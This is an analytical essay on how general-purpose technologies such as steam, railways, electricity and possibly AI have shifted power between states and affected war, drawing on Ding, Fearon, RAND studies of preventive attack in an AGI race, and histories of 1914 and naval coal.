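How quickly a new technology shifts power is crucial, and Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is largely about this. Discussing the book, Drezner and colleagues contrast Ding's view with the leading-sector account, in which long-cycle theorists look for the country that dominates a few new industries. Ding looks instead for the country that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, which depends on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt it. He calls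 the schools and training systems that produce them "skill infrastructure".

His first case is Britain in the industrial revolution. Britain gained its advantage by mechanising many trades, helped by associations that connected mechanical and civil engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs, and by institutes that gave night lectures to mechanics. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the leading chemists and strong scientific schools, but the United States moved ahead in productivity because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread widely through its factories.

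The third case is Japan's failed challenge to the United States. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, Wellisz (2024) recalls how much Americans in the 1980s feared that Japan would overtake them through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japanese firms led in several of these industries, but computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

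Japan is the best evidence against the leading-sector account, since the new industries were growing there and it still did not overtake the United States. David Kang, a contributor to the roundtable, has a simpler explanation. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed much higher output per head to have an economy of the same size. Ding replies that Japan's output per head peaked at about 85 percent of the American level in the early 1990s and its total output at 71 percent.

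Those two figures cannot come from the same measure. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so with 85 percent of American output per head, its economy would have been a little over 40 percent as large. The higher figure presumably uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong. By the lower figure, Japan was never close to overtaking the United States, and Kang's objection is strong.

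In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding presents his book as an account of how, if at all, technology brought economic leadership, not as a full explanation of why Britain became a great power. The theory doesn't directly explain war, but it has a useful implication for it. In Ding's cases the gains took decades to appear, and Drezner points out that a power transition would therefore begin long before anyone saw its results. If power really shifts this slowly, a declining state loses very little in any one year and can usually do better by bargaining than by fighting.

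### One overtaking without a war

The United States overtook Britain without fighting it. Around 1900, Britain gave way in several disputes, including those over Venezuela's border and control of a future canal across Central America. The bargaining model predicts this outcome when power shifts slowly, because the declining side accepts worse terms every few years and no single concession is large enough to justify a war.

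But Germany's economic rise was gradual too, and Britain fought Germany in 1914, so speed alone does not explain the difference. Rasler and Thompson argue that a declining leader to some extent chooses which challenger to fight. It is more likely to fight one that is nearby, has a different political system and culture, relies on armies and territory more than on sea trade, and competes in the same advanced industries. Germany was close to Britain, was building a large battle fleet and had the strongest army in Europe. The United States was an ocean away and shared Britain's language and much of its politics.

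This explanation is plausible, but with four factors and only a few transitions, almost any outcome could have been explained. The factors also do not show that technology caused the war, because most of them are geographical or political.

Ding argues that Britain was overtaken in productivity not by Germany but by the United States, which became its ally. If he is right, the loss of technological leadership does not explain why Britain went to war with Germany.

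The shift in power that best fit the inequality in 1914 was between Germany and Russia. Many German leaders expected rearmament and new military railways to make Russia much harder to defeat within about three years, and some of them preferred war sooner to war later. Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered in the July crisis. But the expected military change was large and would happen over a short, fairly predictable period, which was not true of the Anglo-German rivalry.

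Japan's later rise led to trade disputes with the United States but no threat of war. Japan fell short economically, relied on an alliance with the United States for its defence and had no nuclear weapons. A technological challenge from an ally is very different from a challenge from an armed opponent, even in the same industries. Today's competition between the United States and China has more of the features on Rasler and Thompson's list, apart from distance.

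### Would advanced AI shift power faster?

If AI spreads as steam and electricity did, a shift in power between states would take decades, which is reassuring. In the roundtable on Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be different because it could drive its own diffusion. An AI system that could design better AI and train engineers to install it, as steam engines could not do for themselves, might shorten the shift to a few years.

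*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) analyses three scenarios in which states might attack to secure the advantages of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or deny them to a rival. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

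The inequality suggests one explanation for that last finding, which may seem odd because the state without AGI has more to fear. If a state's chance of winning is 90 percent, with *c* and *d* as before, a fall of less than two points is enough to make war worthwhile. At 30 percent, the fall has to exceed eight points. A strong state already expects most of the prize, so its rival has little left to offer in exchange for peace. The weak state stands to lose more later but has a poor chance of winning if it attacks now.

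The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches much the same judgment but defines the danger more broadly. It covers "preventive military action", whereas the first version discussed preventive wars. An attacker loses less in a limited strike than in a war, so a smaller shift in power could justify a strike, at least if the attacker expects no heavy retaliation. A low probability of war therefore doesn't imply an equally low probability of an attack.

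Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the revised framework's four variables in the newsletter *Import AI 430*: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The inequality has counterparts to the first three but not the fourth, because it assumes that a stronger rival will use its strength. A government that expected the rival to leave it alone would have much less reason to attack.

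According to the RAND paper that Clark quotes, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first. There is some evidence that people reason like this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants advised on how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Participants in an exercise face none of the consequences, so this is weak evidence about what a president would do, but it does suggest that disagreements over how to respond would come from different beliefs about the advantage of being first.

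### Why the shift might not lead to war

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AGI would create a serious commitment problem between nuclear powers. Before nuclear weapons, a state's ability to defend itself depended on its economic size and its armies. That is mostly no longer true for states whose nuclear forces can survive an attack. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 percent of America's, but no one can safely invade it.

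Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid if it cares enough about the outcome. In terms of the inequality, a rival's AGI would barely reduce a nuclear state's ability to protect its most important interests, and the cost of attacking such a state would be enormous.

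AGI could undermine nuclear deterrence if it let one state destroy all of another's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop nearly all of them from landing. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The defender can add decoys, separate its control systems from outside networks and move its weapons at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

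This reasoning applies less to states without nuclear weapons, and to territory that a nuclear state does not regard as vital. Fearon accepts that the first army to use AGI well might seize such territory. He also expects costly and possibly dangerous arms racing if AGI makes nuclear forces look less secure. He worries more that individuals and small groups could use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, which is a different problem from one state overtaking another.

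Karl Mueller's chapter in the same volume is about how leaders' beliefs can differ from the truth. A government might attack because it wrongly thinks a rival will soon be able to disarm it. Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so she thinks faster and more open development could be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, arguing that the race itself pushes companies and states to neglect safety. If beliefs matter most, openness about progress could reassure or alarm a rival, depending on what it learns.

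In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr questions whether there will be a sudden shift. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in many fields, to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Many of the benefits would take years to realise, because people would still have to test new drugs and build new products. On this view, no single moment would give one state absolute dominance or give its rival a clear last chance to attack.

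Part of this argument is a forecast that could easily be wrong, because AI abilities might jump quickly, especially if AI systems speed up AI research. But Mazarr's conclusion depends only on the claim that turning those abilities into military power takes time. Fearon similarly argues that new weapons take time because someone has to build the factories and train the forces. The claim is weakest for cyber operations, where the new capability is software and could be in use almost at once. Fearon allows that a one-sided ability to disable an opponent's command systems could greatly help a conventional attack in the short run.

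Mazarr also criticises mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal for keeping the peace through threats of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would disable any rival project heading for AI dominance, and that fear of this would deter such projects. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly when the other had become dangerous, so each would watch for signs of a breakthrough and might strike on a false alarm. He adds that stability during the Cold War came from each side's ability to survive an attack and hit back, rather than from a standing threat to attack first.

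His alternative is for both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, track each other's progress, and avoid falling far behind. They would also protect their AI systems by hiding, dispersing and hardening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient, whatever course the technology takes. Promises are the least reliable part of such a plan because the commitment problem undermines them. Dispersal and hardening don't depend on trust, since they make an attack less likely to succeed.

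It is uncertain whether Chinese leaders expect AI to shift power suddenly. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that influential people in China appeared more doubtful than their American counterparts that scaling up language models would lead to superintelligence. Mazarr likewise found that, when he wrote, neither the Chinese nor the American government was acting as if it would soon face a decisive disadvantage. He warns that this could change if a single clear threshold came into view.

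## How steamships, railways and electricity changed the capacity for war

A government needs the means to fight as well as a motive, and either can change without the other. Steam and electricity changed how far armies and navies could travel, how many soldiers they could feed and how quickly orders reached them. When sending forces becomes cheaper, a government may act on an ambition it has held for decades, even if no rival has grown stronger. Harrison and Wolf partly attribute the rise in conflict after 1870 to this effect.

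### Gunboats and colonial conquest

The historian Daniel Headrick has built much of his work on the difference between motive and means. In *Imperialism and Technology*, he observes that historians have argued at length about why Europeans wanted empires (trade, religion, prestige, personal glory) but mostly took for granted that they could conquer them. Those motives were much older than the expansion between 1800 and 1914, when the share of the world's land that Europeans controlled rose, by one account, from 35 percent to 84.4 percent.

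Early in the nineteenth century, European conquest was reaching its limits. Afghans defeated a British army, France suffered heavy losses in Algeria, and expeditions into sub-Saharan Africa kept failing. Sailing warships dominated the oceans but could do little in rivers and shallow seas. Steam gunboats could go upstream and work close to shore. They needed coal along the way, which gave navies a reason to hold coaling stations.

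In China, where cities and trade lay along the rivers, steamboats allowed a relatively small force to control large areas, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by Headrick. Steamboats were a major factor in Britain's victory in the Opium War of 1839–42. One of them was the *Nemesis*, an iron-hulled steamer owned by a commercial firm, the East India Company. A picture from 1842, reproduced on The Victorian Web, shows it destroying Chinese war junks in the Canton River.

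Fearon's $100 example, in which neither state accepts less than $30, helps to explain the effect of such an advantage. Suppose that gunboats and better rifles raise the attacker's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent and cut its costs from $20 to $5. The attacker now rejects anything below $85. The defender, whose costs have not changed, would lose more by fighting than by giving up the whole $100. One would therefore expect many threatened states to submit, and war to break out where the defender misjudged the new weapons or valued its independence more than the model allows. Both happened. Japan signed a treaty without a war in 1854, after the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam warships.

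Besides steam, Headrick discusses medicine, especially quinine against malaria, which opened much of Africa to Europeans, and firearms, which he credits with making conquest "cheap, easy, and rapid". Britain's earlier conquests in India owed more to tactics and organisation than to weapons. The advantage in firearms was temporary, because by about 1900 many non-Western peoples were acquiring modern weapons and learning the tactics that went with them. Nobody has separated steam's share in colonial conquest from that of rifles and quinine, and the three were often used together.

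Hardly any of this violence appears in counts of interstate war, because few of the defeated polities qualified as states. Even China did not qualify until about 1860, when European diplomats took up permanent posts in Beijing, so the Opium War is not on the list of interstate wars. Lists of wars also leave out surrenders without a battle. Conquest also removed polities that might otherwise have entered the count later.

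### Railways and mass armies

Before railways, most armies lived off the land because supplies were hard to carry. The farms along the route therefore limited how many men could march together. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Railways could carry men, food and ammunition over long distances, and the telegraph let commanders direct much larger forces. In 1864, Prussia moved more than 15,000 men and 4,600 horses 175 miles by rail in six days, according to HistoryNet, a popular history site. That is about 29 miles a day, roughly double the usual pace of a marching army.

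In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) tested how much railways mattered. They collected data on the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and analysed the 443 cases in which a great power was at war in a given year. The table gives their averages and the share of all great-power years that included a war.

| Century | Average armed forces in war years | Share of population serving in war years | Share of great-power years with a war |
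|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 65% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 60% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 25% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 23% |

The main rival explanation for mass armies is nationalism. In 1793 the French revolutionaries declared a *levée en masse*, a general call-up of citizens, and many scholars date the mass army from then. Onorato and his co-authors compared each country's wartime forces before and after 1789, and before and after 1859, when France made the first large military use of railways in its Italian campaign. They found no detectable change after 1789. After 1859, forces were about 2 million men larger on average, and the share of the population serving was about two percentage points higher.

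The jump in army size after 1859 could have many causes, so the analysis also included the length of each country's railways. Every extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime. With track included, the estimated jump after 1859 shrank from 2 million men to about 220,000, no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding population, income, literacy and democracy reduced the estimate for track to between 32,000 and 35,000 troops per 1,000 kilometres.

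States that planned for large armies might have built more railways for that reason, which would exaggerate the effect of railways on army size. Onorato and colleagues respond with evidence from the economic historian Dan Bogart. Governments that expected conflict tended to nationalise their railways, and nationalised railways then grew more slowly than private ones. Private owners held 93 percent of track in Bogart's sample of countries in 1860 and still held 74 percent in 1900. This is a good reply, but track length may also reflect industrial strength that income per head doesn't capture.

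The two world wars are a more serious difficulty, because the results change when both are left out, though not when only the First is. Britain is the only country with a continuous record from before the French Revolution to the end of the twentieth century, and the breaks in its figures come in 1914 and 1954, not in the 1850s. As the table shows, the share of the population serving was no higher in the nineteenth century than in the seventeenth. Railways made armies of millions possible, and governments raised such armies when they fought wars that seemed to require them.

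Nationalism may have helped armies grow once countries had railways. The study uses literacy as a rough measure of national feeling because schools taught national loyalty. Literacy has no effect on army size by itself but a positive effect in countries with long railway networks. Universal conscription, with no exemption for property owners and no right to pay a substitute, came mostly after the railway. Austria adopted it in 1868, Russia in 1874, France in 1905 and Italy in 1907. Prussia, which adopted it in 1813, is the main exception.

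Onorato and his co-authors think later technology reversed the trend. Great powers with cruise missiles mobilised a smaller share of their people, presumably because they could strike from a distance. But few great powers fought large wars after 1970, so the evidence is weak. In 2025, Russia and Ukraine each had several hundred thousand soldiers in their war, even though both also had precision weapons and vast numbers of drones.

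### Did railway timetables cause the First World War?

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor thought railways did more than enlarge the First World War. He wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", a line quoted in Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. The argument starts from the German war plan, usually named after General Alfred von Schlieffen. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and could mobilise faster than Russia, so it planned to send most of its army west, defeat France and then turn east before the Russians were ready.

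The plan depended on Russia's weaker railway network. 1914-1918-Online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014) reports that Germany and Austria-Hungary had 32 railway connections to the Russian border, while Russia had 13. Russia needed a month or more to gather its troops, at least twice as long as its opponents. This lead shrank with each day of Russian preparation that Germany did not match.

The inequality for a declining state shows why that is dangerous. A government that values next year at 0.9 of this year values tomorrow at about 0.9997 of today, so a rival can offer it only 0.03 percent of the prize in return for a day's delay. With the same odds and costs as before, an immediate attack would be worthwhile if the government's chance of victory were falling by more than about 0.013 percentage points a day. But this assumes that nothing can stop the loss. Russia could have halted its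 preparations, so the timetables alone did not rule out a settlement.

The events of late July 1914 fit parts of Taylor's account. On 24 and 25 July, Russia's government decided to begin secret measures that would speed up a later mobilisation, and German intelligence detected them. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned that the military position was worsening daily. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned on 29 July that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary, and at 3 a.m. the next day he urged Vienna to accept a negotiated settlement. On 31 July Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, offered to support any reasonable German proposal, and to stand aside if France and Russia refused it. By then Russia had ordered general mobilisation, and Germany went to war on 1 August.

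In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate how to interpret this sequence. Marc Trachtenberg, a political scientist, largely accepts that Russian mobilisation cut short a diplomatic process that might have succeeded, but he doubts that diplomacy was moving towards peace before the military interfered. Hardly anyone had discussed the terms of a settlement before the armies began to move, and governments became interested in compromise only because war looked likely. In his view, the Russian measures both frightened Germany into negotiating and pushed it towards attacking while it still could.

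The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks the order of the mobilisations is a distraction. He argues that German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because it might be their last chance to fight before Russia grew too strong. If so, the timetables affected only when the war began. The historian Stephen Schuker likewise argues that only Germany's governing elite wanted to strike first, and that they had no evidence that Russia would turn hostile after rebuilding its army and strategic railways. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, finds Germany's fears more reasonable than Schuker does.

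Few historians now accept Taylor's claim as he put it. *The Great War*, an essay in The National Interest, describes Barbara Tuchman's similar reading in *The Guns of August* as mistaken, though valuable during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. It also reports that historians, including German ones, now give more weight to German responsibility than to accident. The more modest claim that railways left diplomats less time is much easier to defend. Grey's offer might have mattered if it had come six or seven days earlier, and slower armies would have given it a few more days to take effect.

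Mistaken beliefs about railways may have done more to bring about war in 1914 than mobilization timetables did. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that railways, machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large and growing advantage. A defender can rush reserves along its own lines, while an attacker has to march beyond the end of its railway and repair what the enemy has destroyed. Yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly. If leaders had understood that railways favored the defender, they would have had less reason to hurry.

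### Electricity and the industries behind armies

Electricity had less dramatic effects on war, and observers at the time predicted them badly. In 1911 a magazine forecast that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up distant ammunition stores. Ding and Dafoe find that electricity changed armed forces mostly through searchlights, telephones, radio and the electrical control of guns. Dreadnought battleships, which Britain introduced in 1906, used electrical range finders and communications to direct heavy guns at long range. Many judged British interception of German radio messages to be the most important single factor in defeating Germany's submarines in the First World War.

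The same study also describes an indirect effect of electricity. Electric motors made mass production easier, and mass production supplied the armies of both world wars. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

Electricity changed both industry and armed forces slowly. American factories electrified rapidly only in the 1920s, about four decades after the early dynamos and light bulbs. Even the first countries to adopt military radio and electrical gun control did not use them widely until just before the First World War. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers feared losing authority aboard their own ships. Armed forces also had trouble keeping skilled people. In the years before the war, American civilian employers paid about $100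 a month for the skills of an army electrician-sergeant, whose own pay was about $40.

Ding and Dafoe's argument about power centres on this dependence on civilian skills. Drezner and the political scientist Michael Horowitz had expected general-purpose technologies to spread quickly to weaker armed forces and narrow the gaps between states. Ding and Dafoe expect the opposite wherever the stronger armed forces are also backed by the stronger civilian industry, and test this by comparing Britain with Russia.

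Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. It imported key equipment, including high-voltage transformers, and could not replace it when the First World War cut off supplies. Its armed forces had tried hard to get ahead in electrical technology by sponsoring research, training scientists and subsidising firms. They did well in a few fields, such as electric mines, and jammed Japanese ships' radio signals in 1904. But at Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from poorly encrypted radio messages, and captured about 100,000 men.

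Ding and Dafoe look at submarines to check whether Russia's general poverty might explain all this without any special role for electricity. Submarines appeared in the same period but had few uses outside war. Russia kept much closer to Britain in this technology. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its *Bars* class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, compared with 15 sunk by British submarines there.

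The comparison is evidence against the idea that the Russian armed forces were simply hostile to new technology. It is weaker evidence against poverty as the explanation, because a poor state can concentrate its few good engineers on eighteen submarines but not on every signal unit, port and gun battery at once. The comparison supports the claim that a broad technology needs a broad base of skills, but it does not show whether the electrical industry mattered separately from schooling and wealth.

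On this evidence, electrification could preserve a balance of power as easily as upset it. The leading military powers keep or extend their lead if they also have the strongest electrical industries. But the balance can change a great deal if the strongest industry is in a country with small armed forces, as in the United States before 1917, and that country decides to arm. German leaders feared Russia's growing numbers of soldiers and strategic railways, but electrification worked against that trend because Russia lacked the electrical industry to command its soldiers well.

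### What the electricity case suggests about AI

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to affect armed forces more through many smaller improvements in communications, intelligence, logistics and factory production than through autonomous weapons. They also expect a wide base of engineers to matter more than star researchers, as in Ding's account of economic leadership. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its full military effect might not come until around the 2050s. Influential articles they reviewed had predicted substantial effects within ten to twenty years.

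The 2050s date is a rough estimate. It adds about forty years, roughly the lag for electricity in American factories, to the early 2010s, when breakthroughs came in deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Ding and Dafoe date the end of military electrification to the Second World War, some 75 years after the dynamo, and the same delay would put the military effects of AI in the late 2080s. But AI might spread much faster, because it reaches users as software over networks that already exist.

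Military use of AI in 2025 and 2026 fits the argument about breadth better than the argument about delay. In 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff to find targets. This is the kind of unglamorous use that Ding and Dafoe expected. In Ukraine, however, both armies had by then taken only a few years to adopt drones with software that keeps them on target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal. A single application can spread quickly while the reorganisation of a whole army takes decades, just as submarines spread quickly in the same period that armed forces were slowly reorganising around electricity. Armed forces publish too little about results to show how far the reorganisation around AI has gone.

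### Larger wars or more of them

The evidence that these technologies made wars larger and carried them further is much stronger than the evidence that they made wars more frequent. The share of great-power years with a war fell from 60 percent in the eighteenth century to 25 percent in the nineteenth, and was 23 percent in the twentieth, while average wartime forces grew more than fifteenfold. Railways cannot explain most of that fall, since the nineteenth-century figure includes the decades before armies used them. But the figures don't support the idea that being able to move and supply millions of men made great powers fight more often. Onorato and his co-authors examined only years of war, so their results concern the size of wars and not the chance of one starting.

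Railways may also have raised the number of conflicts by helping to create new states. *The train wrecks of modernization* (Pengl, Muller-Crepon and colleagues, 2025) compared areas of Europe before and after railways reached them between 1816 and 1945, and found that railways on average increased separatist mobilisation and secession. Separatist conflicts are mostly within states, but successful secession creates new states, and Harrison and Wolf found that the number of conflicts rises with the number of states. However, most of the new states after 1945 came from the end of overseas empires, which the railway study does not cover.

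Colonial conquest is the best evidence for the claim that making force easier to use led to more fighting, because European governments attacked places they had previously been unable to reach or hold. It is also the case where the effects of motive and means are hardest to separate. Industrial Europe had steamers that could go up the rivers of Africa and Asia, and, as Headrick notes, its demand for the raw materials there was growing rapidly.

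## Securing coal, copper and rubber

Coal for warships was harder to buy than most raw materials because a navy needed it in particular harbours at particular times, often thousands of miles from home and sometimes during a war.

### Range, bunkers and the right kind of coal

A sailing warship could stay at sea until its food and water ran out. Steam made warships dependent on coal only gradually, because early engines were so inefficient that ships kept their masts and saved the engine for battle and emergencies. *Steam Power and Sea Power* (Gray, 2018) describes HMS *Devastation*, launched in 1871, as the first ship in Britain's Royal Navy to rely on steam alone. At full power it burned 150 tons of coal a day, and a journalist who joined one of its trials remarked that it would be a useless hulk without that coal.

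Designers had to sacrifice other features to increase a ship's range. Brown, in *When Dreams Confront Reality*, a history of attempts to refuel warships at sea, points out that coal bunkers took up space and weight at the expense of guns, armour, speed and living quarters. The HMS *Inflexible* of 1876 had 8,400 horsepower and room for 1,300 tons of coal. The HMS *Inflexible* of 1907 had 41,000 horsepower and room for just over 3,000 tons. Power had risen almost fivefold and bunker space less than two and a half times, though better engines partly made up the difference by burning less coal for the same work.

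Refuelling also kept ships away from where they were needed. In 1903 a British lieutenant, A. C. Dewar, considered a blockade of the French port of Toulon by twelve battleships based at Malta, about 550 miles away. He calculated that each ship could stay off Toulon for 10.5 days and would then be gone for 5.8 days to take on coal. About four of the twelve would therefore be away at any time, and the navy would need nineteen to keep twelve there continuously.

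Navies tried to solve the problem by transferring coal at sea. In an American trial of 1899, a battleship towed a coal ship while a cable carried bags of coal between them at 20 to 22 tons an hour. At that rate, filling the bunkers of the later *Inflexible* would have taken nearly six days. By 1905 a British system was expected to move 80 tons an hour, but battleships in harbour could load 200 to 300 tons an hour by the First World War. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, bought one set of the equipment in 1908, and Brown found no evidence that anyone used it.

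Not all coal suited warships. Some British coals gave off so much smoke that crews could hardly see the channel into port, and smoke on the horizon revealed a fleet's position. After trials in the 1840s the Admiralty came to prefer a hard coal from the deeper seams of South Wales, which produced the most energy and the least smoke and residue. According to Technics History's *Britain’s Steam Empire* (2023), the Admiralty insisted on Welsh coal at every port where its ships refuelled, even where there was other coal nearby.

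### Britain's hold on the supply

The best naval coal thus came from one coalfield, close to the sea, in the country with the largest merchant fleet. Ships brought bulky food and raw materials to Britain and needed a cargo for the way out, which coal provided. *Coal as a Freight, Coal as a Fuel* (Allan, 2020) describes how Welsh coal served as ballast and helped to pay for Britain's imports, and how private firms and alliances of firms set up coaling stations around the world. The Royal Navy depended heavily on this commercial trade, as Gray's thesis, *Black Diamonds* (2014), also shows. The navy hired private colliers when it needed them and had no reason to own many.

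Other navies depended on the same trade without controlling it. In its war with Spain in 1898, the United States bought Australian coal for its fleet at Manila and used British colliers to help deliver it. Between 1907 and 1909 President Theodore Roosevelt sent a fleet of battleships around the world to display American power. About 90 percent of its coal was American, but American colliers delivered only 7.5 percent of the total. British colliers delivered 70 percent, and the rest came from stocks on shore. According to a confidential memorandum of 1910, the voyage would have been impossible with American resources alone.

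Russia struggled to get coal for the Baltic fleet it sent to fight Japan in 1904–05. Britain, which was Japan's ally and bound by the rules of neutrality, refused to supply the fleet and pressed France to do the same. The Russians had to load inferior coal from hired German colliers in whatever sheltered waters they could find. They reached the Tsushima Strait after repeated delays and lost most of their ships. Besides poor coal, the fleet had badly trained crews and many old ships.

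No power attacked Britain to break its hold on coal, although this kind of denial might be expected to cause wars. In peacetime Britain sold Welsh coal to almost anyone, and the naval historian Andrew Lambert notes in his foreword to Gray's book that the sales let British intelligence watch foreign fleets preparing for war. Rivals also had other options. Germany and the United States had enormous coalfields of their own, so they had enough energy but lacked good fuel and friendly ports overseas. The United States responded to the shortage of 1898 by buying twenty colliers during the war and later building ten more.

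### Did coal drive expansion?

Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, fits the claim best. Steamers between Suez and India needed somewhere to refuel, so British forces seized the port from the Sultan of Lahej in 1839, after an attempt to buy it failed. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, made the station far more valuable. Fearing Ottoman advances near the port, Britain then made the surrounding rulers its dependants, and its protectorate eventually covered 100,000 square miles of Arabia, an area larger than Great Britain.

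Few other conquests follow this pattern so closely. Technics History links the British occupation of Egypt in 1882 to the canal, which carried steamships and telegraph traffic to India, but Egypt's foreign debts and a nationalist revolt also mattered. Many of Britain's most useful stations, including Gibraltar, Malta and the Cape, had been British since the age of sail. Gray describes some late nineteenth-century annexations as defensive, but the danger he mentions is a rival shutting out British trade, not ships running short of coal.

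The British government was also slow to protect the coaling stations it had. A royal commission under Lord Carnarvon delivered its final report on their defence in 1882, but Gray finds that little happened while the Liberal prime minister William Gladstone set policy. Spending rose later in the decade, as rivals grew and the public became more enthusiastic about empire and the navy. If fuel had been the main reason for taking territory, governments would probably have worried sooner about an enemy seizing the stations.

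The United States had a growing navy and hardly any stations overseas, which makes it a useful test of whether countries took islands to get coal or needed coal overseas because they had taken islands. The historian Peter Shulman's work mostly supports the second explanation. According to the publisher's summary of his book *Coal and Empire*, posted on the book blog America Reads (2015), Americans before 1898 preferred to solve the problems of coal with new technologies rather than new territories. The war with Spain left the United States with Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines, and defending them created a new kind of demand for coal. In *Inventing the Logistics of Empire*, Shulman (2011) dates the navy's systematic planning of fuel supplies to the years after the conquest.

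His earlier doctoral thesis, *Empire of energy* (2007), gives coal a larger role in American expansion and describes an increasingly single-minded effort by the navy to control strategic ports between the Civil War and 1898. The two accounts are compatible if naval officers wanted harbours and politicians usually declined to provide them. The Senate never approved an 1867 treaty to buy two of the Danish West Indies, and in 1870 it rejected the annexation of the Dominican Republic, which had a bay well suited to a naval base. The United States did obtain harbour rights by treaty in Samoa (1878) and Hawaii (1887).

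Some of the pressure came from people who hoped to make money. *Peter Shulman's Coal and Empire* (Zeringue 2015) reproduces Shulman's account of Ambrose Thompson, a Philadelphia promoter who lobbied the navy in the 1850s for a station at Chiriquí, in what is now Panama, next to where he expected to open vast coal mines. Shulman concludes that the claim that Chiriquí's coal had strategic value served to promote Thompson's investment and did not rest on geological evidence. Nobody had established that the coal would suit steamships. A government document calling a harbour vital for fuel is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, at least when the claim began with a promoter.

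Several disputes over stations came close to fighting, but governments settled them:

- In 1885 Germany and Spain both claimed the Caroline Islands in the Pacific. Pope Leo XIII mediated, and Spain kept the islands while Germany gained trading rights and permission for a coaling station.
- In 1889 German, American and British warships faced one another in the Samoan harbour of Apia. A hurricane wrecked most of them, and the three governments agreed to supervise the islands jointly.
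- In 1891 American warships gathered off Haiti while the United States asked for a lease on the harbour of Môle-Saint-Nicolas. Haiti refused, and the ships went home.

No interstate war seems to have begun mainly over a place to refuel. The closest case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, which opened with a Japanese attack on the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, a leased base in Manchuria, but the negotiations before the war were about control of Manchuria and Korea. Fearon's model would predict the absence of such wars, since a harbour is easy to lease, share or pay for, and a navy that fails to get one can usually use another.

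### Giving up coal for oil

Britain's advantage in coal lasted only while navies burned it. *A Farewell to King Coal* (Ediger and Bowlus, 2018) examines why Britain, Germany and the United States began to change to oil between 1898 and 1917. Oil holds more energy than the same weight of coal, lets a ship go faster and needs far fewer men in the boiler room. Because it flows through a hose, a ship can refuel quickly without exhausting its crew, and refuelling at sea became practical.

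Ediger and Bowlus argue that military rivalry hastened the change to oil, which is usually explained only by these advantages and by price. Each navy wanted the faster ships first, and none could safely leave them to a rival. The Naval War College Foundation's *Feeding Greyhounds* (2021) similarly describes American officers who saw oil as a way to make rival coal-fired fleets obsolete. According to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Petroleum and Sea Power*, the war with Spain, fought far from American ports, had already shown them the drawbacks of coal. The USS *Texas*, the last American battleship built with coal-fired boilers, needed 2,891 tons to fill its bunkers, all shovelled by hand.

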